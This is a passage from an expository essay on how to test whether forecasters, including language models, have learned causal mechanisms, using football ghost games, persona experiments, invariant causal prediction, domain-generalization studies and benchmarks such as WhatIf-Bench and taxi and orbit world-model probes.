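One way to keep using those matches is to train a model only on text written before them. Gao and colleagues cite two examples from 2026, DatedGPT and a model by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu. The second has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and learned from a trillion words and word fragments filtered by date. Like a human forecaster at the time, a model with a cutoff in April 2020 could have learned from the conflicting studies by Ponzo and Scoppa and by van de Ven, but not from matches played after the restart.

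Date-limited models are smaller and less capable. Llama-3.3-70B has about 17 times as many parameters as the model by Kelly and colleagues, and Eliseev and Seleznev report that the date-limited models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models. A small model might fail because it cannot follow the question, so researchers should first check that it can answer similar questions about causes whose effects were well documented before 2020.

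Another option is to register forecasts before a known change. If a league orders a club to play its next home match behind closed doors, researchers can collect forecasts with and without the closure before the match is played, so the result cannot be in any model's training data. But such closures are rare, and researchers must wait for enough matches to measure the effect. They also need to supply current news, because the training data doesn't cover recent events.

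Live forecasting competitions avoid recall in the same way. Meyer and colleagues cite the M6 competition, which scored forecasts of financial assets against values that did not yet exist when the forecasters made their predictions. But overall accuracy does not show whether a forecaster would change a prediction by the right amount if a cause disappeared. A forecaster can also score well on average by following the news and knowing how often similar events happen.

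### Personas and the assumption of equal leakage

In his study of the 2021 inflation failure, Stevanović accepted that memory might distort every forecast and tried to cancel it out. He gave Claude and ChatGPT the same economic data with different *personas*, or assigned biographies. The experienced persona was an economist who remembered the oil embargo and stagflation of the 1970s. The young persona had started work in the mid-2000s, and a neutral one had no career history. If memory adds the same amount to two forecasts, subtraction removes it:

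(experienced + leakage) − (young + leakage) = experienced − young

Using data through December 2020, the experienced persona forecast average inflation of 3.87 percent for 2021, and the young persona forecast 2.42 percent.

Equal leakage is a demanding assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two personas would forecast 4 and 2.5 percent without memory, and that the remembered outcome is 7 percent. If memory moves each forecast 40 percent of the way to 7, the forecasts become 5.2 and 4.3 percent. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, even though both personas rely on memory to the same degree.

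Memory could also create the whole gap. Suppose both forecasts would be 2.5 percent without recall, but the experienced biography triggers recall and moves its forecast a third of the way to 7 percent. The forecasts would then be 4.0 and 2.5 percent, close to what Stevanović found. He recognizes this danger, since articles about the inflation of 2021 often discuss the 1970s.

Stevanović's defenses do not rule out unequal recall. The biographies mention only events from before 2020, but later articles could still have linked those events to 2021. The neutral persona's forecasts always fell between those of the other two, but this could also happen if one biography encouraged recall and the other discouraged it. Stevanović also points out that the gap narrowed during the year, which he thinks is hard to explain by unequal recall because the remembered outcome stays the same.

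The gap narrows by October mostly because both personas had the same official figures for the first nine months by then, so they could differ only over the last three. Dividing the gap by the share of the year still to be forecast gives a fairer comparison.

| Date of data release | Months still to forecast | Gap in the annual average | Gap per month still to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 12 | 1.45 points | 1.45 points |
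| April 2021 | 9 | 1.70 points | 2.27 points |
| October 2021 | 3 | 0.38 points | 1.52 points |

The personas disagreed about the remaining months slightly more in October than in January. The gap fell after April but did not steadily close as new data arrived.

The young persona's prompt also described its view of inflation as anchored to two decades of low and stable rates, which is close to asking for a low forecast. The experiment shows that a biography can change a model's forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the change comes from reasoning about experience. To check directly whether leakage is equal across the two personas, researchers could ask each for the actual inflation figures of 2021, without supplying any data, and compare the probabilities they assign to the correct answers.

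### Paired questions about an invented league

The difference between a language model's forecasts for the same match with and without a crowd can also measure the crowd effect in those forecasts. Real ghost games are unsuitable because the model may remember the score from the empty ground, while the same match with a crowd never took place. Leakage would therefore affect the two forecasts unequally. An invented league avoids this problem because it has no real scores for the model to remember.

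The question could describe a league with full grounds, where home teams do 0.26 goals better than equally strong visitors. Two invented clubs of equal strength are about to meet, and the model must give the expected home margin. In one version, 25,000 home supporters attend. In the other, the ground is empty because of a safety inspection. Everything else is identical, and the prompt does not mention a pandemic. Each version goes to a fresh session, so the model never sees the two together. The score is

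implied fall = average margin with the crowd − average margin without it

Further versions can catch a model that gets the right number for the wrong reason. The table assumes that the crowd is worth 0.10 goals and the ground 0.16, and that the two effects are additive.

| Ground | Supporters | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|
| Home club's own | Home | 0.26 |
| Home club's own | None | 0.16 |
| Home club's own, with a new league sponsor | Home | 0.26 |
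| Shared by both clubs | Home | 0.10 |
| Shared by both clubs | None | 0 |
| Home club's own | Visiting only | Probably below 0.16 |

A model that halves home advantage whenever something unusual happens would be nearly right in the second row, but it might also change its prediction because of the sponsor. A model that treats the crowd and the ground as a single factor would fail when the clubs share a stadium.

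It is easier to estimate the fall in goals precisely from a model's answers than from real matches. If the answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 goals, running each version 800 times gives the implied fall a standard error of 0.01. Researchers should spread those runs over different club names and wordings, because a single phrasing may consistently produce an odd answer. Even then, the evidence from real matches is too imprecise to show whether an answer of 0.07 goals is more accurate than one of 0.14.

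A correct answer would still not prove that the model could have predicted the effect in May 2020. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest checking a task for lookahead bias by asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened later. Here, an analyst who had read Hegarty and Whelan could simply halve home advantage. The invented league prevents the model from recalling particular scores, but not from applying a published finding. The versions with a shared stadium or only visiting supporters are harder to answer that way, although researchers have written about derbies too.

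A correct answer also wouldn't show that the model accounts for the crowd when the prompt doesn't draw attention to it. Researchers could test this by mentioning the attendance once in a page of routine match details and checking whether the forecast still changes.

A model with an April 2020 training cutoff could not have taken its answers from the ghost-game studies. If it failed on questions that a current model answered correctly, the difference could be due to either the studies or the current model's greater ability. Training two models of the same size and design, one on text up to April 2020 and the other on text up to 2022, would help separate these explanations.

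## How many breaks, and of what kind, a causal conclusion needs

All the ghost games came from one pandemic, which remains a problem even if a test rules out recall. Statisticians have studied how many changes an observer must see to identify the causes of an outcome from the data. What each change affects matters more than how many changes there are.

### Finding causes by what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned Haavelmo's idea of autonomy into a search procedure. They divide the data into *environments*, each collected under different conditions, and assume that the direct causes obey the same equation in all of them:

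outcome = constant + effects of the causes + noise

The constant, the effects and the distribution of the noise must stay the same across environments, and the noise must be independent of the causes. The causes may change in any way. The assumption fails if something outside the equation acts on the outcome in only some environments.

The procedure has three steps:

1. List every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
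2. For each set, test whether its relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment, both in the coefficients and in the size of the remaining errors. Reject the sets that fail.
3. Keep only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

An invented football example has three candidates and two environments. Each unit of visitors' strength (*V*) lowers the home margin by 1, and each unit of crowd size (*C*) raises it by 1. The third candidate is a newspaper's rating of the home team the next morning (*R*), which equals the margin plus noise. In the first environment, ordinary matches, strong visitors draw larger crowds. In the second, the league sets attendance by lottery, so crowd size no longer depends on the visitors. The table shows the best prediction from each set of variables, with the variance of its errors in brackets. Every variable is measured from its average,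 and each source of randomness has a variance of 1.

| Variables used | Ordinary matches | Lottery matches | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (3) | No |
| *V* | 0 (2) | −*V* (2) | No |
| *C* | 0.5*C* (1.5) | *C* (2) | No |
| *R* | 0.67*R* (0.67) | 0.75*R* (0.75) | No |
| *V*, *R* | 0.67*R* (0.67) | 0.67*R* − 0.33*V* (0.67) | No |
| *C*, *R* | 0.2*C* + 0.6*R* (0.6) | 0.33*C* + 0.67*R* (0.67) | No |
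| *V*, *C* | *C* − *V* (1) | *C* − *V* (1) | Yes |
| *V*, *C*, *R* | 0.5*C* − 0.5*V* + 0.5*R* (0.5) | 0.5*C* − 0.5*V* + 0.5*R* (0.5) | Yes |

The two surviving sets share *V* and *C*, the true causes. The procedure drops the newspaper rating, even though including it halves the error variance.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5 percent of the time, the final list will contain a false cause at most 5 percent of the time. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95 percent of the time, and whenever it does, any variable that appears in every passing set must be a true cause. The list may still leave out some of the true causes.

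With only the ordinary matches, there would be nothing to compare them with, so the procedure would reject none of the eight sets. Because one of those sets is empty, they would have no variable in common, and the procedure would identify no causes.

A second environment is not always enough either. If the newspaper reverses its rating scale and nothing else changes, every set that includes the rating fails, but the other four still pass, including the empty set. This break shows that the rating is only a correlate, but it doesn't show that crowds or visitors' strength matter.

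Peters and colleagues prove that a separate change to each candidate variable is enough to identify all the causes. A single change can also be enough if it affects a cause that all the other causes influence and that influences none of them, provided the effects don't happen to cancel out. Crowd size meets these conditions in the example, so one lottery was enough.

The procedure's best practical result used many more changes. Peters and colleagues applied it to activity levels of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To predict the effect of deleting a gene, they used only strains that lacked other genes. The procedure identified eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct, compared with 9 percent for random guessing. None of the four other methods they tested had more than two correct pairs among its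 top eight. But the procedure gave very few answers for so many experiments, and when they relaxed the requirement for how well the model had to fit, only nine of 21 pairs were correct.

### What one pandemic leaves undecided

In football's restart, the matches before and after it would be the procedure's two environments. Suppose every match before the restart had a full crowd and three substitutes per team, and every match after it had no crowd and five substitutes. The procedure would not reject a model using only crowd size, because no two matches with the same crowd size come from different environments. For the same reason, it would not reject a model using only the number of substitutes. The two models share no variable, so the procedure would identify no cause.

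If the analyst left out substitutes, the procedure would identify the crowd as a cause even if the substitutes had caused the entire change in the outcome. The 5 percent guarantee would not apply, because the substitutes would affect the outcome without being in the equation. A third environment with no crowd and three substitutes, such as a larger set of closed-door matches from before the pandemic, could distinguish the two explanations.

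Peters and colleagues also describe a version of their method that tolerates a few environments in which something acted directly on the outcome. With two environments and one allowed exception, a set of variables has to fit only one environment, which any set can do. Allowing for one break that acts directly on the outcome therefore requires at least three environments.

Observers could also learn more from a single break by assuming that it changed only a few mechanisms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues propose, as the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that small changes in the distribution of the data usually come from changes in only a few of the underlying mechanisms. A model that follows the true causal order should then need few repairs, while one with the wrong order may need many.

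In the lottery example, a model in causal order has four parts: how strong the visitors are, how the crowd depends on their strength, how the margin depends on both, and how the rating depends on the margin. A model in reverse order starts with the rating, then predicts the margin from the rating, the crowd from the margin, and the visitors' strength from the margin and the crowd. Both models describe the ordinary matches perfectly, but the lottery changes only the second part of the causal model and all four parts of the reverse one.

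The hypothesis is plausible when a club must close its ground as a punishment, but less so for the pandemic, which changed much more than the size of the crowd.

### When coping with change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs well across a sufficiently large range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

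They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the best possible one. A *local intervention* changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, each with a given probability. Let Σ be the set of all such mixtures, and let δ be the largest regret the agent ever has:

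expected payoff under σ ≥ best possible payoff under σ − δ, for every σ in Σ

An observer who sees the agent's choices under every mixture can then reconstruct a causal model with probabilities *P*′ that are close to the true probabilities *P*:

|*P*′(variable given its causes) − *P*(variable given its causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has some regret, the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

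The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. As an illustration, take a bet that pays the home team's margin in goals and costs the bettor the same amount when the visitors win. The home team is 0.2 goals weaker than the visitors, and home advantage in a full ground is 0.26 goals, so the bet is worth 0.06 goals. If the ground will be empty with probability *p*, the value falls to

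0.06 − *k* × *p*

The half-and-half forecaster, who thinks *k* is 0.13, stops betting when *p* exceeds 0.46. The crowd-only forecaster stops at 0.23, and the ground-only forecaster never stops. The value of *p* at which a forecaster stops betting therefore shows what they think *k* is.

Two forecasters can disagree widely even when the regret is small. If the half-and-half forecaster is right, the crowd-only forecaster loses at most 0.03 goals per bet by stopping too early. So an observer who knows only that a bettor's regret on this bet is below 0.03 goals cannot tell which of the two values of *k* the bettor uses.

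The ghost games are the one mixture in which *p* is 1. Both of these forecasters would decline the bet, which would show only that each thinks *k* is more than 0.06. A numerical forecast would give *k* itself, but no information about the effects of travel or familiarity with the pitch.

The theorem requires an agent to cope with mixtures of interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and in the main application the agent is told of each change. Its decision must also not affect the environment. The last condition holds for a football forecast but not for a central bank, whose interest rate changes the inflation it is trying to control, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases. One successful forecast after one break falls far short of these conditions. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information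 in a causal model, not that the agent stores that model as a separate component.

### Sixteen tasks where causes alone did worse

If causal relationships are more stable than others, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task covered different *domains*, such as groups of people or places, so they could train models in some and test them in others.

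They sorted each task's variables using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. Obesity was "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure was *anti-causal*, meaning an effect of the disease.

Models that used every available variable were the most accurate, within statistical error, in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in new domains than that of the causes-only models. The causes-only models' accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they always predicted the most common outcome. In all five tasks with anti-causal variables, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant causal prediction on six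 tasks, and it returned any causes in only one.

This is strong evidence against discarding everything except known causes when the aim is accuracy on data like these. But the strict lists of causes were often very short, with five of 7,491 variables for two hospital tasks. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causes-only models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Such models may do badly because they lack most of the causes. In 15 tasks, models using the broader "arguably causal" lists lost about as much accuracy in new domains as models using all the variables.

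Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, which guarantees that predicting from causes gives the best protection against the worst possible shift. Real shifts may be much milder. If a new state has the same kinds of people in different proportions, for example, the best guess for each kind of person stays the same, so there is no reason to discard useful information.

### A reply, and whether it protects the theory too well

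In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks where they found the largest advantage for using all variables. Many of the non-causal variables had almost the same relationship with the outcome in every domain, while the relationship changed a great deal for some variables that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task. It is therefore unsurprising that the causes-only models did worse.

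They also simulated an outcome that depends on a cause *x* and on non-causal variables, whose contribution is multiplied by *s*. In the training data, *s* was 1. The model with all variables did better when *s* was also 1 in the test data, and the causes-only model did better when *s* was −1. We can find where the ranking reverses by using a single non-causal variable with a coefficient and variance of 1.

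| *s* in the test data | Mean squared error, all variables | Mean squared error, cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

A non-causal relationship must lose more than half its strength, whatever its coefficient, before a forecaster who ignored it does better than one who still relies on it. In the ghost games, home advantage fell by roughly 0.09 to 0.13 goals from 0.26, which is close to that threshold. A forecaster who kept the old value therefore did at least as well as one who had never allowed for home advantage.

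The variables labelled "non-causal" in the simulation appear in the equation that generates the outcome, just as the cause does, and differ from it only in that their effects change. The simulation therefore shows that stable relationships forecast better than unstable ones, which is uncontroversial, but not that causal relationships are the stable ones.

The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that a "causal" variable whose relationship shifted was either wrongly classified or confounded by something unmeasured. Either may be true in these data. But if researchers reclassify every unstable cause after seeing the results, no result can count against the claim that causal relationships are stable. The theorem follows from its assumptions, so data can only test the practical claim that researchers can identify causes well enough for the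 theorem to help.

Researchers can still test that claim if they commit to predictions beforehand. They could classify the variables, measure in separate data how much each non-causal relationship shifts, and then predict which model will do better in each new domain. The claim would gain support if causes-only models did better where the non-causal relationships had lost most of their strength and worse elsewhere. It would be weakened if models with all variables still did better where those relationships had lost most of their strength.

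In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. They find that most of the leading test datasets seem not to meet these conditions, and they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that pooling different kinds of test cases can make harmful shortcuts look harmless.

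### Missing causes and their stand-ins

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, based on hidden factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome and differ between domains. Non-causal variables can help by carrying information about these factors.

The accuracy figures in their later conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, suggest that the short lists of causes were a large part of the problem. In new domains, a widely used decision-tree method was right 69.9 percent of the time with the strict causes, 76.7 percent with the broader list of arguably causal variables, and 77.0 percent with all variables. A simple neural network did slightly better with the broader list than with all variables, at 73.8 against 73.3 percent.

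In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) work out when a stand-in, or *proxy*, for a missing cause helps. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a hidden cause, an observed cause and noise. The proxy equals the hidden cause minus the observed one, plus its own noise. Each source of randomness has a variance of 1. Models trained on undisturbed data have the following mean squared errors.

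| Change in the new environment | Observed cause only | Observed cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause rises by 2 on average | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to the observed cause | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to the proxy | 2 | 2.5 |

Only the last change makes the proxy harmful, and only when the added variance exceeds 2. When the hidden cause shifts, the proxy becomes more useful because it shifts too. Invariant causal prediction would also fail under that shift, because no set of observed variables keeps a stable relationship with the outcome.

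A break can therefore favor a model that uses a non-causal proxy even though the mechanism producing the outcome is intact. Zuo and Wang propose a program that uses the inputs in a new environment to determine whether to rely on the proxy. The program must first be trained on environments that include several breaks that disrupted the proxy. When they applied it to census incomes, the improvement was small.

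Causal knowledge can also help without excluding other variables. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new variables from old ones, guided by an approximate causal diagram. When tested on census data from other states or a later year, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its original performance. In two of the three tests, a rival program guided by correlations did worse than using the original variables alone. These results partly offset Nastl and Hardt's findings, though they don't show that using only causes would have worked as well.

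The worst-case guarantee matters most when people have reason to exploit a shortcut. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) studies people who change their own data to get a better prediction. It describes the same trade-off, in which using only stable variables gives protection but may discard useful information, while using every variable risks unlimited error. Lucas had a similar worry about economic policy.

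### Which breaks are worth the most

A break is most informative when it greatly weakens the suspected shortcut and leaves the mechanism unchanged. If the shortcut still works, a model that relies on it will keep doing well. If the mechanism also changes, a model that had learned it correctly may fail.

The form of the shortcut also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that simple shortcuts that shift strongly are the easiest to remove. In one test on images of handwritten digits, color was a misleading clue. With 500 training images, an ordinary program was right 69 percent of the time after the shift, compared with 82 percent for one that saw the images in gray. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90 and 93 percent, so more data alone can also make a program less vulnerable.

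*From Training to Deployment* (2026) proves that each of the detection methods it compares finds some shortcuts that the others miss, depending on how the data shift. A shortcut may also survive every shift in the data. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns that a feature can be stable across domains without being causally effective, like the hot dog sales in the earlier example.

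The earlier probabilities give a rough idea of how many breaks an observer needs. In the strict invented test, one pass raised a 30 percent belief in the mechanism to 77 percent, and a second independent pass would raise it to about 96 percent. The betting market's success raised the same belief only to about 35 percent, and an observer would need 13 independent passes of that kind to raise it above 90 percent.

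Passing the same kind of break repeatedly would not provide independent evidence that a predictor models the mechanism. A bookmaker who always halves home advantage in a crisis would pass every time matches were played without crowds and home advantage fell by about half. A better second test would remove the crowd, the travel and the familiar ground together, so that home advantage should be close to zero. The NBA's 2020 bubble came close to this, and a bookmaker who only halved home advantage there would have been wrong.

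## Building artificial breaks with known answers

Researchers can't stage another NBA bubble, but they can empty the grounds in a simulated league and leave the substitutes, the weather and the fixture list unchanged. They set the value of *k* in the program, so they know the right answer without estimating it from noisy results. Telling the full crowd effect from half of it would take thousands of real ghost games. A simulator can play each match twice with the same luck, once with a crowd and once without, which gives the exact difference. Researchers can also repeat the test with a different cause removed, which brings them closer to the wide range of changes that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

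The drawback is that a forecaster may do well in an artificial world and badly in the real one, or the reverse. Several of these tests have also led to disputes about whether the forecaster or the test was at fault for a failure.

### WhatIf-Bench

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) is a large set of forecasting tasks of this kind. It uses 100 series, such as the load on a server or the traffic on a road, from four established simulators: OpenDC for data centers, GridLAB-D for power grids, SUMO for road traffic and EPANET for water networks. In each task, one to five outside variables, called *covariates*, affect the series. An *event* temporarily multiplies the covariates by chosen factors. The forecaster receives a history with one to 64 events, plus the future values of the covariates, and must predict how the series responds to one more event.

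In a *Replay* future, the new event repeats the covariate values of an earlier one. In a *Novel* future, the new event's covariate values fall outside the range in the history. For example, if the largest factor so far was 8, the new one will usually be between 13 and 20. Ashok and colleagues produced 37,665 tasks by varying the number of covariates, the number and length of events, and the length of the history.

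Their main measure is the *skill score*:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (forecaster's error ÷ error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than repeating the last value scores zero. If a forecaster's error is a quarter of this baseline's error on one task and equal to it on another, the geometric mean of the two error ratios is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, so its skill is 50 percent.

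Ashok and colleagues tested two language models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), seven pretrained numerical models (t0-gamma, TimesFM-3, TS-ICL, Timestral, TabPFN-3.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2) and three simple regression methods. The table shows some of the results, with the language models at their higher reasoning setting. The Novel score for t0-gamma is calculated from its other two scores.

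| Forecaster | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 77.3% | about 44% |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The forecasters' skill ranged from 48 to 85 percent on Replay futures and from −7 to 50 percent on Novel ones. The regressions lost the most skill. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, so newer language models may do better.

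One relationship in the traffic tasks shows why Novel futures are hard. Fuel use is multiplied by e^(0.12 × (*f* − 1)), where *f* is the factor applied to a measure of how unsteadily people drive. At factors of 4 and 8, fuel use is 1.4 and 2.3 times normal. A straight line through those two points predicts 4.5 times normal at a factor of 18, but the correct value is 7.7. A decision-tree method would stay near 2.3, because it cannot predict much beyond the highest value in its training data.

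Skill on Novel futures also fell as events changed more covariates together. Claude and Gemini both scored 75 percent when one covariate changed, but 19 and 15 percent when five did, below t0-gamma's 27 percent. On Replay futures, the number of covariates made little difference. The Novel results are discouraging for forecasting through events like the pandemic, which changed crowds, fixture lists and substitutions at the same time.

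But some of that decline reflects missing evidence. Every event in a task changes all of its covariates at once. If a history contains a single event, in which two covariates quadrupled and the series rose by 40 percent, no method can determine how much each contributed. For the same reason, no one can separate the effect of the crowd from that of the extra substitutes using only the restart. Ashok and colleagues included such tasks deliberately because real planners often have little evidence. They also report results by the number of past events.

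More past events generally helped on Novel futures. Claude's skill rose from 24 percent with one event to 58 percent with 64, and Chronos-2's rose from 6 to 35 percent. But only long histories with short events can fit 64 events, so these increases partly reflect differences in the kind of task. When Ashok and colleagues compared tasks that differed only in the number of events, Claude gained about 12 points and TimesFM-3 about 5, while TiRex-2 lost 7.

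### An unseen value is not a removed cause

Ashok and colleagues point out that success on Novel futures doesn't prove that a forecaster has learned the mechanism, because these futures include only some of the possible changes. None of them removes a cause. In football terms, a typical Novel future is a match with 18 times the usual crowd, when past crowds had reached eight times the usual size. Forecasting that match well would be little evidence that the forecaster could predict a match in an empty ground.

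Zero can also differ sharply from other low values, as it did in the May 2020 estimates for yellow cards. A test of removal should therefore set a covariate to zero after a history in which it never came close to zero. The forecaster might not be able to infer the effect from the numbers alone, so they would also need another basis for predicting it, such as a description of the mechanism.

The benchmark also cannot show whether a forecaster confuses causes with their correlates, because every covariate in it affects the series. A harder version would include correlates that don't affect the series, like the hot dog sales in the earlier example. Ashok and colleagues suggest adding misleading covariates in future work.

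The simulators supplied only the undisturbed series. Ashok and colleagues wrote the formulas for the covariates' effects themselves, because the simulators often failed or behaved erratically under large changes. Some of these formulas are unrealistic at extreme values. One of them adds

6 × (e^(1.1 × (*f* − 1)) − 1)

seconds to the average time that vehicles lose in traffic when their acceleration is multiplied by *f*. At a factor of 18, the delay is nearly 800 million seconds, or about 25 years. A forecaster with a sound model of traffic would never predict that.

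Ashok and colleagues say that they are testing only whether a forecaster can learn a relationship from its history, not whether it knows physics. They replaced the variables' names with meaningless labels so that the language models couldn't use what they had read about traffic or water pipes. This largely prevents recall, but it also excludes knowledge that might have helped in May 2020, such as the experiments on crowd noise and referees. A related project, DoTime's *Leaderboard*, compares forecasts with the true answer in fully synthetic causal systems, but its published scores are preliminary.

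### A simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* (December 2025), Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas used a simulated economy to ask how far the Lucas critique applies to modern neural networks. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, on data from a *New Keynesian* model. In this standard model, a few equations determine inflation, the interest rate and the output gap (how far output is from its normal level). They then tested the network on policy settings that were not in its training data.

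Over 50 periods, the network's forecasts nearly matched the simulated outcomes but slightly underestimated the extremes. Gupta and Imas also traced the effects of three separate shocks, including a change in monetary policy. The network usually predicted the right initial direction and roughly the right size in the long run. In between, its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. A linear regression on past values had about ten times the network's mean squared error. Gupta and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the Lucas critique in practice for modest changes in policy, but don't eliminate it.

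kawine, in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, welcomed the result as another case of general methods with enough computing power beating methods built on human knowledge. The experiment is poor support for that view, because all the training data came from a model that economists had designed.

The main objection is that the network received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs. The economics blog whymacro, in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, points out that such a model's output depends on nothing else, so the network only had to learn the model's calculations. This is like telling a football forecaster the true values of *a* and *k* and asking for the home margin. Economists have to estimate a real economy's parameters and cannot observe its shocks directly. The regression received only past outcomes, so its larger error is weak evidence of which method would do better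 with equal information.

The test settings also came from the same distribution as the training settings, so the network was mostly interpolating between settings it had trained on. According to whymacro, Apoorva Lal tried settings further outside the training range and found that the forecasts and the predicted effects of shocks got worse.

Gupta and Imas responded with another experiment, in which the network received only the observed outcomes and had a substantially lower error than a Kalman filter. But whymacro notes that the filter learned from a single series, whereas the network had trained on many. When a Kalman filter has the correct equations for a linear economy with normally distributed shocks, no other method can have a lower expected squared error. The network's advantage therefore probably came from more information about this family of economies, and the comparison doesn't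 show how the network would respond to a new policy.

In a stricter experiment, researchers would train the network on economies whose central banks react weakly to inflation, then test it on one whose central bank reacts strongly. They would give the network the new policy rule and past outcomes, but not the other parameters. They could calculate the right answer from the economic model's equations.

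Simulated data can also train a forecaster for the real economy. Quarterly economic series rarely have more than a few hundred observations, a problem that *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib and Tan, 2025) addresses with simulated data. According to whymacro, about 90 percent of the training data came from simulations of an economic model, and the network made its forecasts from past economic data alone. It predicted well that interest rates would stay near zero, but when inflation surged, it assigned most of the probability to deflation.

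### Taxi rides with forced detours

A street map is a simpler artificial world, because every legal move is known. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on sequences of turns from taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose a legal turn 99 percent of the time, but it did much worse when the researchers forced detours. The street map implied by its routes looked nothing like the real one.

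Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and concluded that it contained a very accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect this from the activity at least 90 percent of the time. They also correctly predicted the next intersection for 89 percent of legal turns.

A network may not use a signal that researchers can read from it, so Beckmann and colleagues edited the signal for the taxi's position to match a different intersection. The network then usually chose the correct turn for that intersection, which is good evidence that it used the map.

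They attribute the failures to the network losing track of its position. In the detour test, they replaced about three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, until it had just enough moves left to reach the destination. It arrived on 63 percent of rides and made an illegal turn on 26 percent. The forced turns usually led away from the destination, so the taxi was often still far from it after many moves, which had hardly ever happened in training. The signal for its position then weakened, and the network sometimes chose a turn that was legal only at some other intersection. A football program could fail similarly if it had the right *k* but misidentified which matches had no crowd.

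When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. Some of those failures may be unrelated to the map, because the network had trained on random walks and tended to wander.

The detour test was a poor guide to what the best network had learned, but it correctly showed that networks learned the map much better from random walks than from efficient routes. Networks trained on the shortest routes, or on slightly altered versions of them, completed almost none of the rides, and their internal activity reliably identified only 13 and 17 percent of intersections.

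### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with his law of gravity. Both accounts predict ordinary orbits well, but only Newton's predicts what happens when a mass changes. Suppose half of the sun's mass suddenly disappeared. A planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly the speed needed to escape. A forecaster that only fitted ellipses would wrongly predict that it stays in orbit.

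Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they used an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a model generalizes from a small amount of new data:

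1. Create small datasets in which the output depends only on the true *state*, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on each dataset and collect its predictions for other cases.
3. Check whether it makes similar predictions for similar states, using a model that receives the true state as a benchmark.

The orbit model did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

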